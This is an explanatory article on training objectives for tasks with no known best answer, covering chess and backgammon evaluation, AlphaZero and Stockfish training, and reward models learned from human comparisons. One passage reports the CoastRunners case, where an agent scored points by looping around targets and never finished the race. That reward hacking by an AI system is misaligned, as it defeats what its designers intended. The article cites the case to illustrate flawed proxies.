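# Objective functions for tasks with no known best answer: rating game moves and assistant replies

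## What does training need, and what is missing when nobody knows the best answer?

In machine learning, an objective function is the number that a training procedure tries to raise or lower. For many tasks it is easy to define, because someone can supply the correct output and the objective measures how far the model's output is from it. But nobody can supply the best move in most chess positions, or the best reply to most requests for advice. For these tasks, designers replace the missing answer with a rating, a number meant to show how good a move, position or reply is. Both making ratings and training on them raise problems that training on correct answers does not have.

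### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. Training usually works with a loss, an objective function where lower is better. Each parameter has a derivative, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

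A model with a single parameter shows the whole procedure. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w, and w is 3. For an input of 2, the output is 6. The correct output is 10, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 as the output rises, and the output changes at a rate of 2 as w rises. By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate of −8 × 2 = −16 as w rises. With a step size (the learning rate) of 0.05, w increases by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, from 3 to 3.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76.

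A deep network has the same structure with many more links between parameter and loss. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, multiplies the rates backward from the loss one layer at a time, so a single link with a derivative of zero makes the whole product zero, however large the loss. This would happen if the little model rounded its output to the nearest hundred. A small change in w would then leave the output unchanged, except exactly at the jump from one hundred to the next, where there is no derivative at all. Picking one move from a list, or one word from a vocabulary, causes the same problem.

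Classifying a photograph avoids the difficulty. Suppose a person labels a photograph "cat", and the network outputs a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single label is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability. Here it is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. The loss falls to zero as that probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The probabilities vary smoothly with the network's parameters, so every step from parameters to loss has a derivative. But calculating the loss requires the label, because only the label determines which probability should rise.

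### Why there may be no label

A writer for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, points out that nobody can assign a correct move to every possible chess position, and wonders whether a "correct" move exists in isolation at all. Game theory shows that it does. Chess is finite, hides nothing from either player and involves no chance, so under perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how one could in principle find out which, by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backward. But there are far too many lines to compute. Shannon put the number at around 10^120, and a later estimate puts the number of possible positions at about 4.8 × 10^44. Computers have solved every position only for endings with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings.

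More computing power would not identify a single best thank-you letter, because thousands of versions would do equally well. If one of them were used as the label, the loss would count the rest as mistakes. Chess has the same problem to a lesser degree, since in a drawn position every move that keeps the draw is equally correct.

People can disagree about which advice is better. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse, two sensible people may prefer different replies because they weigh security and ambition differently. People disagree even on much narrower questions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers set the criteria themselves, yet they agreed with one another on the better summary only 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some of those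 pairs were presumably too close to call, as with the thank-you letter, and the figure does not separate near-ties from real differences of opinion.

These differences affect what a rating can be checked against. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in. In chess the true objective is to win, and the result measures that, but only once the game is over and without showing which move was responsible. A letter or a piece of advice usually has no such result, so nearly any number available for training is a proxy. Games can have bad proxies too. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries article describes how OpenAI trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for points collected by hitting targets. The program scored well by leaving the route to hit more targets, and did not finish the race.

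### Imitation as a substitute

The simplest substitute for a missing label is the choice a person made. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a backgammon program, Neurogammon, on records of 400 games in which he had played both sides. Each recorded move served as the correct answer for its position. The program won the 1989 Computer Olympiad and played at the level of an intermediate human player.

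Modern imitation has the same form. The model is a policy, a set of probabilities over possible moves or replies. In the notation of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average of ℓ(a, f(s, θ)) over an expert's record. Here s is a situation, a is the expert's action in it, f is the policy's output and ℓ is the loss for that step. With cross-entropy, ℓ is −ln π(a | s), the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the expert's action. A language model writes its reply in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of its token losses. Developers of assistants call this kind of training supervised fine-tuning.

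Imitation takes relatively few resources and can improve a model a great deal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, says imitation teaches "form", and leaves taste and judgement to training against a judge or a checking program. In Go, DeepMind trained the first policy network of its program AlphaGo on 28 million positions from human games, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026) the network then chose the expert's move 57% of the time. Play was weaker than that figure suggests. The same book reports that a network trained only by imitation, moving without any look-ahead search, won 11% of its games against the open-source program Pachi. DeepMind next trained its imitation network further on the results of games against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the imitation network in 80% of games and Pachi in 85%, according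 to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

So how closely a policy matches experts is a poor guide to how well it plays. The successor program AlphaGo Zero is a clear example. DeepMind compared a network trained purely on self-play with one trained on human games. The self-play network was worse at predicting expert moves throughout training, yet it ended up about 500 Elo points stronger, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). On the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, a 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. Many of the self-play network's "wrong" predictions were probably better moves than the expert's.

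A model's imitation loss can also fall while its play gets weaker. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tuned a chess model separately on the games of 14 top players. The version that imitated the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had the largest fall in cross-entropy on games held back for testing, from 3.039 to 2.862. It also lost the most strength, dropping from 1890 to 1850 Elo against a chess engine, even though Nakamura is a far stronger player than the model. The drop is only about twice the margin of error on each rating, and the other 13 versions lost no measurable strength.

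Imitation is still a reasonable objective when the goal is human-like play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the best current predictor of human chess moves, which matches the human's move 57.1% of the time. One proposed use is reproducing natural mistakes, which a tutor might want. To get strong play from the same network design, *Chessformer* changes the training target to the moves favoured by a chess engine's search in games against itself. Under that target, a human blunder that Maia-3 should predict would count as a wrong answer.

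*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a simple setting, a model trained to imitate several experts cannot outperform the best of them through ordinary sampling. If each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given position, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of the experts' policies. Its average reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

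A model trained to imitate players can outperform them if it samples at low temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the options already most likely. Suppose many players each find the best move 60% of the time and make different mistakes the rest of the time. Sampling from their average policy also finds the best move 60% of the time, but always taking the most probable move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues trained one chess model only on players rated up to 1000 and another only on players rated up to 1300, and at very low temperature both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them, which the researchers attribute to less diversity in the games. Low temperature works like a majority vote, so it removes only the mistakes that players do not share.

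For written replies, the evidence comes from people's preferences. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons why training a model to imitate human writing doesn't always make it write well. The loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it rewards putting probability on poor demonstrations as well as good ones. They trained one model to imitate summaries written by Reddit users and another, a tenth of the size, on a rating learned from human comparisons. People preferred the imitation model's summary to the user's own 43% of the time, and the smaller model's 61% of the time. Longer summaries account for part of the advantage, but the team's largest feedback-trained model still won about 65% of comparisons after a correction for length. Models could clearly produce better replies than the human's, but imitation would have scored those replies as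 errors.

### Three replies, scored two ways

For example, suppose a policy gives reply A a probability of 0.5, reply B 0.3 and reply C 0.2 for some request. A person wrote A, so A is the label and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Now suppose a rater sees all three replies and gives A a score of 1, B a 3 and C a 0.

Networks produce such probabilities from one raw score per reply by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a raw score is the reply's probability, minus 1 if that reply is the label. Here the derivatives are −0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. A step of size 1 directly on the scores therefore raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.2.

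| Reply | Rating | Probability before | Probability after one imitation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the label) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The ratings did not affect the step, so the best reply loses about twice as much probability as the worst one only because it started out more probable.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the imitation gradient as if the policy were sampling its own replies and receiving a reward of 1 for an exact match with the expert's reply and 0 for anything else, including a better reply. Each match is also weighted by one over its probability, so a match at probability 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as one at probability near 1. They argue that this weighting pushes a model to overfit rare examples, and they found that imitating worked solutions lowered one small model's accuracy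 on olympiad mathematics problems from 15.9% to 12.6%. Training on the same solutions with the weight cancelled gave 27.1%, so at least some of the drop in accuracy came from the weighting and not from having a single label.

The alternative is to train on the ratings themselves by raising the expected rating, which is the average rating the policy would get over many samples. To calculate it, we multiply each rating by the probability of its reply and add the results: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.4. The imitation step in the table lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.38, but it also lowers the expected rating from 1.4 to 1.23. If imitation training continued to the end, the policy would always give A, which has a rating of 1. The expected rating would reach its maximum of 3 if the policy always gave B.

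To compute 1.4, someone only had to rate the available replies, and judging a reply is often easier than writing a good one. The rater didn't have to know the correct reply, or even whether a reply better than B was possible.

Two questions remain. The first is where the ratings of 1, 3 and 0 come from, since training will raise a mistaken rating as readily as a sound one. The second is how to compute a gradient. With three replies, we can write out the sum and differentiate it, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. We can rate only the few replies sampled during training, and the chain rule doesn't work through the sampling step.

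## How is a game move rated when the game is unsolved?

The only exact rating a game provides is its result, scored as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This score applies equally to every move, so a player who makes 39 good moves and then loses by blundering the queen gets the same 0 as a player who was losing throughout. Researchers call the problem of dividing the result among the moves credit assignment. Most game programs avoid this problem by rating positions partway through the game and judging each move by the position it leads to.

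A solved game doesn't need estimated ratings, because a computer can find the result of perfect play. In 2007, after 18 years of calculations, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw. Chess remains unsolved in late 2026, and exact tables cover only the small endings mentioned earlier. In September, Elon Musk predicted only that chess would be solved "one day", according to Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*. Researchers have solved Go on small boards such as 7 × 7, but people play it on 19 × 19.

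Even an exact rating of win, draw or loss would not distinguish a fast win from a slow one. Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a perfect player has no reason to prefer a quick checkmate to the smallest winning advantage. A program that picked at random among winning moves might keep its win for a long time without getting closer to mate. Endgame tables therefore also store a distance, such as the number of moves to mate.

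A single move can be rated by results alone if the position is played out often enough. Backgammon experts do this with rollouts, in which a computer finishes the game from each candidate position several thousand times with different dice. The move with the best average is presumed to be right. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that experts trusted rollouts in most positions even when the program playing them was only of intermediate strength. But one decision usually took several hours of computing, because each result is noisy. If two moves win about half the time and differ by one percentage point, telling them apart with confidence takes roughly 20,000 games per move. That is too slow during a game, when a program needs a rating it can compute from the position itself.

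### Hand-written evaluation and search

Shannon's solution was to turn chess players' rules of thumb into a formula:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

The symbol Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I stand for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are usually weak, and M stands for legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes losing the king outweigh everything else. Suppose White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, with one more isolated pawn than Black and six more legal moves. The rating is then 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, or about one pawn in White's favour.

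The piece values came from standard chess teaching, but the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 were Shannon's own rough estimates. He also thought that any chess principle probably has counterexamples. Some of the formula's errors are easy to find. For example, if White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead.

Search corrects many of these errors. In a procedure called minimax, the program looks several moves ahead, applies the formula to the positions it reaches, and works backward, assuming each side picks its best option. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which is rated +1. Shannon recommended continuing each line until the captures were over, because the formula only makes sense in quiet positions.

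An exact rating of a chess position could take only three values (win, draw or loss), while Shannon's takes a nearly continuous range. He thought this was appropriate because, in practice, it is easy to win when a queen ahead and difficult when only a pawn ahead. His rating therefore measures something like the chance that a fallible player will go on to win, rather than the result of perfect play. Recorded games contain evidence about that chance.

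### Fitting the weights to results

Logistic regression chooses the weights using game results, so it doesn't need to know the correct move. It converts the rating f into a predicted score p between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f/k)). An even position gives 0.5 and a large advantage gives nearly 1, with the scale k setting how quickly p rises as f increases. The program compares p with the game's result z using the cross-entropy loss, −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p).

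If x is the value of one feature, such as the difference in knights, the derivative of the loss with respect to that feature's weight is (p − z)x/k. If k is 4.1 pawns and White went on to lose the game from the position rated 1.1 above, then p is 0.57 and z is 0. The derivative is 0.57 × 1/4.1 ≈ 0.14 for the knight's weight and −0.28 for the pawn's, because White was two pawns behind. With a step size of 0.1, the knight's weight drops from 3 to about 2.99 and the pawn's rises from 1 to about 1.03.

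A single game's result may be misleading, since White might have lost because of a blunder 30 moves later. Over millions of positions, such accidents largely average out, leaving the typical relation between each feature and the result. Chess programmers have long used a version of this method with squared error instead of cross-entropy. It is called Texel tuning, after the engine that popularised it. The fitted weights still depend on the players who produced the games. If those players often fail to convert an extra pawn into a win, the pawn's weight will be lower than it would be among experts. The weighted sum is also limited to the features that someone thought to include.

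### Temporal-difference learning

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's next backgammon program after Neurogammon, used a neural network instead of the weighted sum and learned from games against itself instead of recorded games. Its network is a value function, a learned prediction of the final result from an intermediate position. Temporal-difference learning trains this function on the differences between its successive predictions. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and training can correct it before the game ends.

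The update rule is

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

Here w stands for the network's parameters, α is the learning rate, and Y(t) is the estimate after t moves. ∇Y(k) is the gradient of an earlier estimate with respect to the parameters, and gives the direction to change them to raise that estimate. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly a new difference corrects older estimates. After the last position, the actual result z, which the rules of the game determine, replaces Y(t+1).

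Suppose a player wins a short game in which their chances of winning were estimated at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. The table shows the total correction to each estimate, before multiplying by the learning rate and ignoring changes in the network during the game.

| Position | Estimate | Correction, λ = 0 | Correction, λ = 0.5 | Correction, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.50 |
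| Second | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.18 | +0.40 |
| Third | 0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

With λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel and every position's rating moves toward the final result, as in logistic regression. With λ = 0 the result directly changes only the last position's rating, and it affects earlier positions over later games as better estimates spread backward. Training with λ = 0 is less noisy, because one lucky roll near the end no longer changes the rating of the opening, but early in training the ratings move toward estimates that are nearly random.

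Tesauro started the network with random parameters and gave it only the number of checkers at each location. In play, the network rated every position the side to move could reach, and the program chose the one rated best for that side. After 200,000 games, a network with just 40 internal units played about as well as Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon had hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to the new network, it played better than every earlier backgammon program.

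In late 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0, with more training and a deeper search, lost 7 points in 38 games. Version 2.1 lost to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Luck has a large effect over 40 games of backgammon, so that last score is weak evidence on its own. But Robertie studied the games and also judged the program close to the world's best players, within a few hundredths of a point per game.

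TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move called slotting, and a program trained on their moves would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's rollouts rated a different move higher, splitting the back checkers. Top players tried it, won with it, and by 1995 had almost abandoned slotting in tournaments.

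Tesauro doubted that the method would carry over easily to chess or Go. Dice force a program into varied positions. Without them, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of games and could then settle on a terrible strategy that still gave consistent results against itself. Dice also make the true value of a backgammon position change gradually as the checkers move, whereas in chess, moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss. Tesauro suggested adding randomness artificially.

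### AlphaZero's loss

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from self-play, with random noise added to its search. Its network has two outputs: v, a prediction of the result between −1 and 1, and p, a probability for each legal move. Training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖², with the sum taken over the legal moves a.

The first term compares the prediction v with the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is the λ = 1 approach, since the target is the final result rather than the next estimate. The last term adds up the squares of the network's parameters θ and multiplies the total by a small constant c. It discourages very large parameters, which can make a network fit its training data too closely.

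The middle term trains the move probabilities with a cross-entropy, as in imitation, but the target π comes from the program's own search instead of an expert's moves. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high average rating, a high p, or few visits. At the end of each line, it uses v to rate the new position and updates the average ratings of the moves it followed. AlphaZero did this 800 times per move in training. π(a) is based on the share of those visits that went to move a, so a move that looked attractive at first but allows a strong reply ends up with a small share.

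Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search returns shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The middle term is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.89. Its minimum is 0.80, when the network's probabilities match the shares. The derivative with respect to each move's raw score is the network's probability minus the search's share, so the derivatives are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Training therefore raises the first move's score and lowers the other two. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the first term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

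The expert that AlphaZero imitates is therefore its own current network plus 800 steps of search, which usually plays better than the network alone. As the network learns to predict the search's choices, later searches start from better probabilities and can find even better moves. The search can also be wrong, and then the network learns the search's mistake. The first term provides a check, because a bad strategy that the network rates highly will lose games, and those losses will lower v. This check is limited because the opponent in those games is the same network. AlphaGo's self-play training made moves from won games more likely, without using a search target.

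### Training Stockfish's network

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, used a hand-written evaluation for most of its history. Experts devised its features and used match results to tune it. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative, using NNUE, a design from shogi programs. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update most of its calculation instead of starting again. The engine needs this speed because it evaluates an enormous number of positions. Version 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, according to the Stockfish project.

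The first big test matched the neural evaluation against the hand-written one over 60,000 games. The Stockfish project reported 24,193 wins, 27,264 draws and 8,543 losses for the network, a score of 63.04%. The Elo system converts a score like this into a difference in strength. A player who is d points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average, so d = 400 × log₁₀(0.6304/0.3696) ≈ 93. Elo measures only differences, and a difference of 93 predicts the same average score between beginners as between engines. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gives a larger figure for the release a few weeks later. That figure covers all the improvements since version 11, although the network accounted for most of it.

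For a while, Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside a neural network. Version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation and gained up to 27 Elo over its predecessor, according to the Stockfish project. That release also included a redesigned network, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the removal, but it does show that the engine no longer needed a formula like Shannon's to keep improving.

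The network's training targets have also changed. In 2020 they were scores from Stockfish's own searches over millions of positions. By version 18 the developers were using more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. They measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18. Leela's network is far too slow for Stockfish's style of search, so the training in effect teaches a smaller, faster network to approximate Leela's evaluations. The ratings still depend on game results, because Leela was trained on them.

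The trainer computes the basic training loss in three steps. First, it uses a sigmoid to convert a position's stored score, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), into an expected result. Second, it blends this with the actual result of the game the position came from, using a weight called lambda (unrelated to the λ of temporal-difference learning). A lambda of 1 uses only the score, and a lambda of 0 uses only the actual result. Third, it converts the network's output with a sigmoid and squares the difference from the blended target.

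For example, suppose a position has a stored score of 100 centipawns and comes from a game that the side to move won. Stockfish formerly used a sigmoid scale of 410, which converts the score to 1/(1 + e^(−100/410)) ≈ 0.56. With lambda at 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.67. If the network's output is 0.50, the loss is (0.67 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.029. The loss is differentiable with respect to the network's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it, in this case by raising the network's output.

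Blending makes sense because the two sources have different errors. The score includes any mistakes in the engine's evaluation of the position. The game result avoids those mistakes but depends on everything that happened afterward. There is no agreed best value for the weight, lambda. In the forum discussion *NNUE — Newbie Questions*, a contributor reported that the engine Arasan had trained at 0.75, and believed that recent versions of Stockfish used 1.0. Stockfish's current trainer can change lambda gradually during training.

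To handle draws more carefully, the current trainer uses one sigmoid for the chance of winning and another for the chance of losing, and combines them into an expected score of (1 + win − loss)/2. A dead draw and a wild position with equal chances for both sides then both have an expected score of 0.5, as they should. The developers have also replaced the square with a power of about 2.5, which would make the loss in the example 0.012. An optional setting penalises the network more when its output is too high than when it is too low.

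### Why a lower loss can mean weaker play

These adjustments are hard to choose because a lower loss does not always mean a stronger engine. In November 2020 the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott was building a new trainer, and his networks were about 80 Elo weaker than the best existing one. Yet when he ran that network through his loss function, its loss was higher than theirs. In *Pytorch NNUE training*, he concluded that the loss was "not representative of ELO (although it is correlated)". He called it a big open question whether anyone could find a loss that matched strength well.

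Part of the mismatch may have come from the measurement. Linscott's loss used a sigmoid scale of 600, while the older training program used about 361, so the strongest network had probably learned from a slightly different target. But training with the older scale did not help much either. Losses at different scales also aren't comparable. If the stored score is 100 centipawns and the network outputs 0, the squared error is 0.0037 at a scale of 410 and 0.023 at a scale of 160. In *Sigmoid scale in neural network training question*, Schulz asked how to choose the scale, and another engine developer, Alvin Peng, recommended trial and error, comparing networks by their game results rather than their loss.

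The mismatch also has a cause unrelated to scales. A loss measures how far each rating is from its target, but choosing a move depends only on which rating is highest. Tesauro had noticed this in backgammon, where TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, although master-level play often depends on smaller differences. The program still chose well because the candidate positions from one roll resemble each other, so the network made nearly the same error on all of them and the errors cancelled in the comparison.

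Two imaginary networks make the point with numbers:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Average squared error | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected score | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | | |
| Network A | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | Move 1 (best) |
| Network B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | Move 2 |

Network B has about a seventeenth of A's loss but picks the wrong move. The cancellation is less complete in an engine that searches deeply, because it compares positions that may be many moves apart and look very different. The loss can also be a poor guide to how well such an engine plays for two other reasons. First, the loss is an average over the positions in the training data, while a search visits many strange positions that rarely occur in real games. Second, the loss doesn't measure speed. If a more accurate network takes twice as long to run, the engine will examine about half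 as many positions in the same time and may play worse.

Better targets don't always help, either. Linscott trained one network from scratch on positions scored by searches 20 half-moves deep, instead of the 5 the team had been using. The deeper scores should be much more accurate, but the result was "disastrous", with far lower Elo. He suspected that they were too hard for the network to learn. This is plausible, since a deep search often finds a tactic that a small network cannot detect from the position alone. It was only one early experiment, though, and Stockfish's later gains with Leela's evaluations show that strong targets can work very well.

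More recent tests also show that the loss function that looks better in theory doesn't always produce the stronger engine. In theory, cross-entropy looks better than squared error for predicting a result. If the network's output is 0.99 and the target is 0, the derivative of squared error with respect to the sigmoid's input is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. With cross-entropy it is 0.99, about 50 times as large. A network trained with squared error therefore learns very little from its worst mistakes. Yet when the developer of the engine Viridithas switched a network from squared error to cross-entropy in early 2026, the new version tested about 6 Elo weaker, with a margin of error of about 4. The engine Winter had earlier done best with an average of the two. Stockfish has moved from cross-entropy to squared error and then to the error raised to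 the power of 2.5, each time because the new version won more games.

A plausible explanation is that cross-entropy gives too much weight to positions that are already decided. If the game is then lost, it penalises a predicted win probability of 99.99% much more than one of 99%, although the difference between the two rarely affects which move an engine should play. The tests compare whole training runs, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

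### Testing by playing games

Engine developers train networks with the loss, but because it is only a proxy, they choose between networks by having them play games. They do this even within a single training run, where the trainer saves successive copies of the network. A script described in Stockfish's documentation plays matches between the copies and ranks them by the results.

Playing games is a slow way to measure small improvements. The 60,000-game test in 2020 had a margin of error of 2.1 Elo. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to 0.5 Elo would take about a million games. Many useful changes to a strong engine add only one or two Elo, and most ideas don't improve it at all.

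To play fewer games, Stockfish's developers use a sequential test, which has no fixed length. They start with two hypotheses, for instance that a change gains 0 Elo or that it gains 3. As results come in, the testing system, Fishtest, calculates how many times more likely they are under the second hypothesis than under the first, and takes the logarithm of that ratio. The change passes if the logarithm rises above an upper limit and fails if it falls below a lower one. With limits of about ±2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), each kind of wrong decision happens roughly 5% of the time. The test ends sooner when the results clearly favor one hypothesis. The Viridithas test used these same hypotheses and limits, and the change failed after 9,362 games with the logarithm at −3.16.

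According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, Fishtest counts results in pairs of games, which gives five possible outcomes, from two losses to two wins. The engines play each opening twice with the colours reversed, so an opening that favours White helps each engine once. Treating the two games as unrelated would overstate the noise, and counting pairs substantially reduces the number of games needed. The limits also use "normalized" Elo, which accounts for the variability of the results. Otherwise a test with many draws and a test with few would need very different numbers of games to detect the same Elo difference. To tune numerical settings, Fishtest uses SPSA, a method that works from match results without needing their derivatives.

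Match results are much closer to the true objective than the training loss is, but they depend on match conditions. Fishtest mostly compares Stockfish with an earlier version of itself in very fast games, and a change could in principle help only under those conditions, so the developers repeat important tests under others. In 2020 the network gained 92.8 Elo in games with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move on one processor thread. With twice the time and eight threads, it gained 89.5 Elo.

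## How is an assistant's reply rated?

Researchers at first rated an assistant's reply by comparing it with one a person had written, because a reply, unlike a game, does not end in a win or a loss. They borrowed two measures, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation. BLEU is based on the share of the reply's words and short word sequences that also occur in the human-written one, with a penalty for replies that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar counts for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. One version measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

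Both measures use wording as a stand-in for meaning. Suppose the reference advice is "You should keep your job". The reply "You should not keep your job" shares five of its six words with the reference, so its single-word BLEU score is 0.83. "Stay where you are for now" gives the same advice as the reference but shares only the word "you", so it scores 0.17.

In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), one speaker suggests seeing a film and the other wants to do something active instead. A program's reply to the suggestion happily agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. That is a perfectly good answer, but its BLEU score is 0. The researchers also compared BLEU, ROUGE and other measures with people's ratings of replies. On Twitter, the best version of BLEU had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ratings, and ROUGE had one of 0.12, while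 the ratings from two groups of human judges had a correlation of 0.95. For technical-support conversations, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

Summaries can vary less than conversational replies, but even for summaries, ROUGE stopped predicting people's preferences as models improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score in about 57% of comparisons between their imitation-trained models, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from their feedback-trained model. Word overlap, which ROUGE measures, is presumably better for identifying a bad summary than for choosing between two good ones.

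### Learning a rating from comparisons

Developers usually show a rater two replies and ask which is better. Asking for a score wouldn't require a reference text either, but two people may give the same reply a 7 and a 5 out of 10, and a rater's standards can drift during a long afternoon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

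They also tested whether training worked better with comparisons or with scores, using a program that knew the true scores in place of the human. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better. The main general argument for comparisons is therefore that people find them easier to give than scores.

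The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into ratings. It assumes that each reply has a rating r, and that the probability of a rater preferring reply i to reply j is

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function with a scale of 1. Ratings of 2.0 and 1.0 predict that the first reply wins with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system, and apart from the scale the formula is the same. A difference of 1.0 here equals about 174 Elo points.

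A reward model is a neural network that outputs the rating, r. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs a single number. The network takes the request and the reply together as input, and the number it computes at the last token is the rating.

Nobody knows what that number should be, but the rater's choice is known, and it can serve as a label. The loss is the cross-entropy from the photograph example, applied to the choice:

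loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

Here w is the reply the rater preferred and l is the other one. If p is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice, the derivative of the loss is p − 1 with respect to w's rating and 1 − p with respect to l's. The table shows how ratings of 2.0 and 1.0 change after one step of size 1 applied directly to the ratings.

| Rater's choice | Loss | Derivatives | New ratings |
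|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.31 | −0.27 and 0.27 | 2.27 and 0.73 |
| Second reply | 1.31 | 0.73 and −0.73 | 1.27 and 1.73 |

The unexpected choice causes a correction almost three times as large. In a real reward model, backpropagation carries these derivatives on to the network's parameters. This step changes only the reward model, not the assistant, although a method called DPO applies a version of this loss to the assistant directly.

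### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between two ratings, so ratings of 102 and 101 fit a comparison exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0. Raters only compare replies to the same request, so adding a different constant to the ratings for each request wouldn't change the loss either. A rating of 2.0 for a poem and 1.0 for a piece of medical advice therefore doesn't mean that the poem is better. A high rating also doesn't mean that a reply is good, since the better of two bad replies still wins its comparison. A chess program's expected score can't be shifted in this way, because 0.5 always means even chances.

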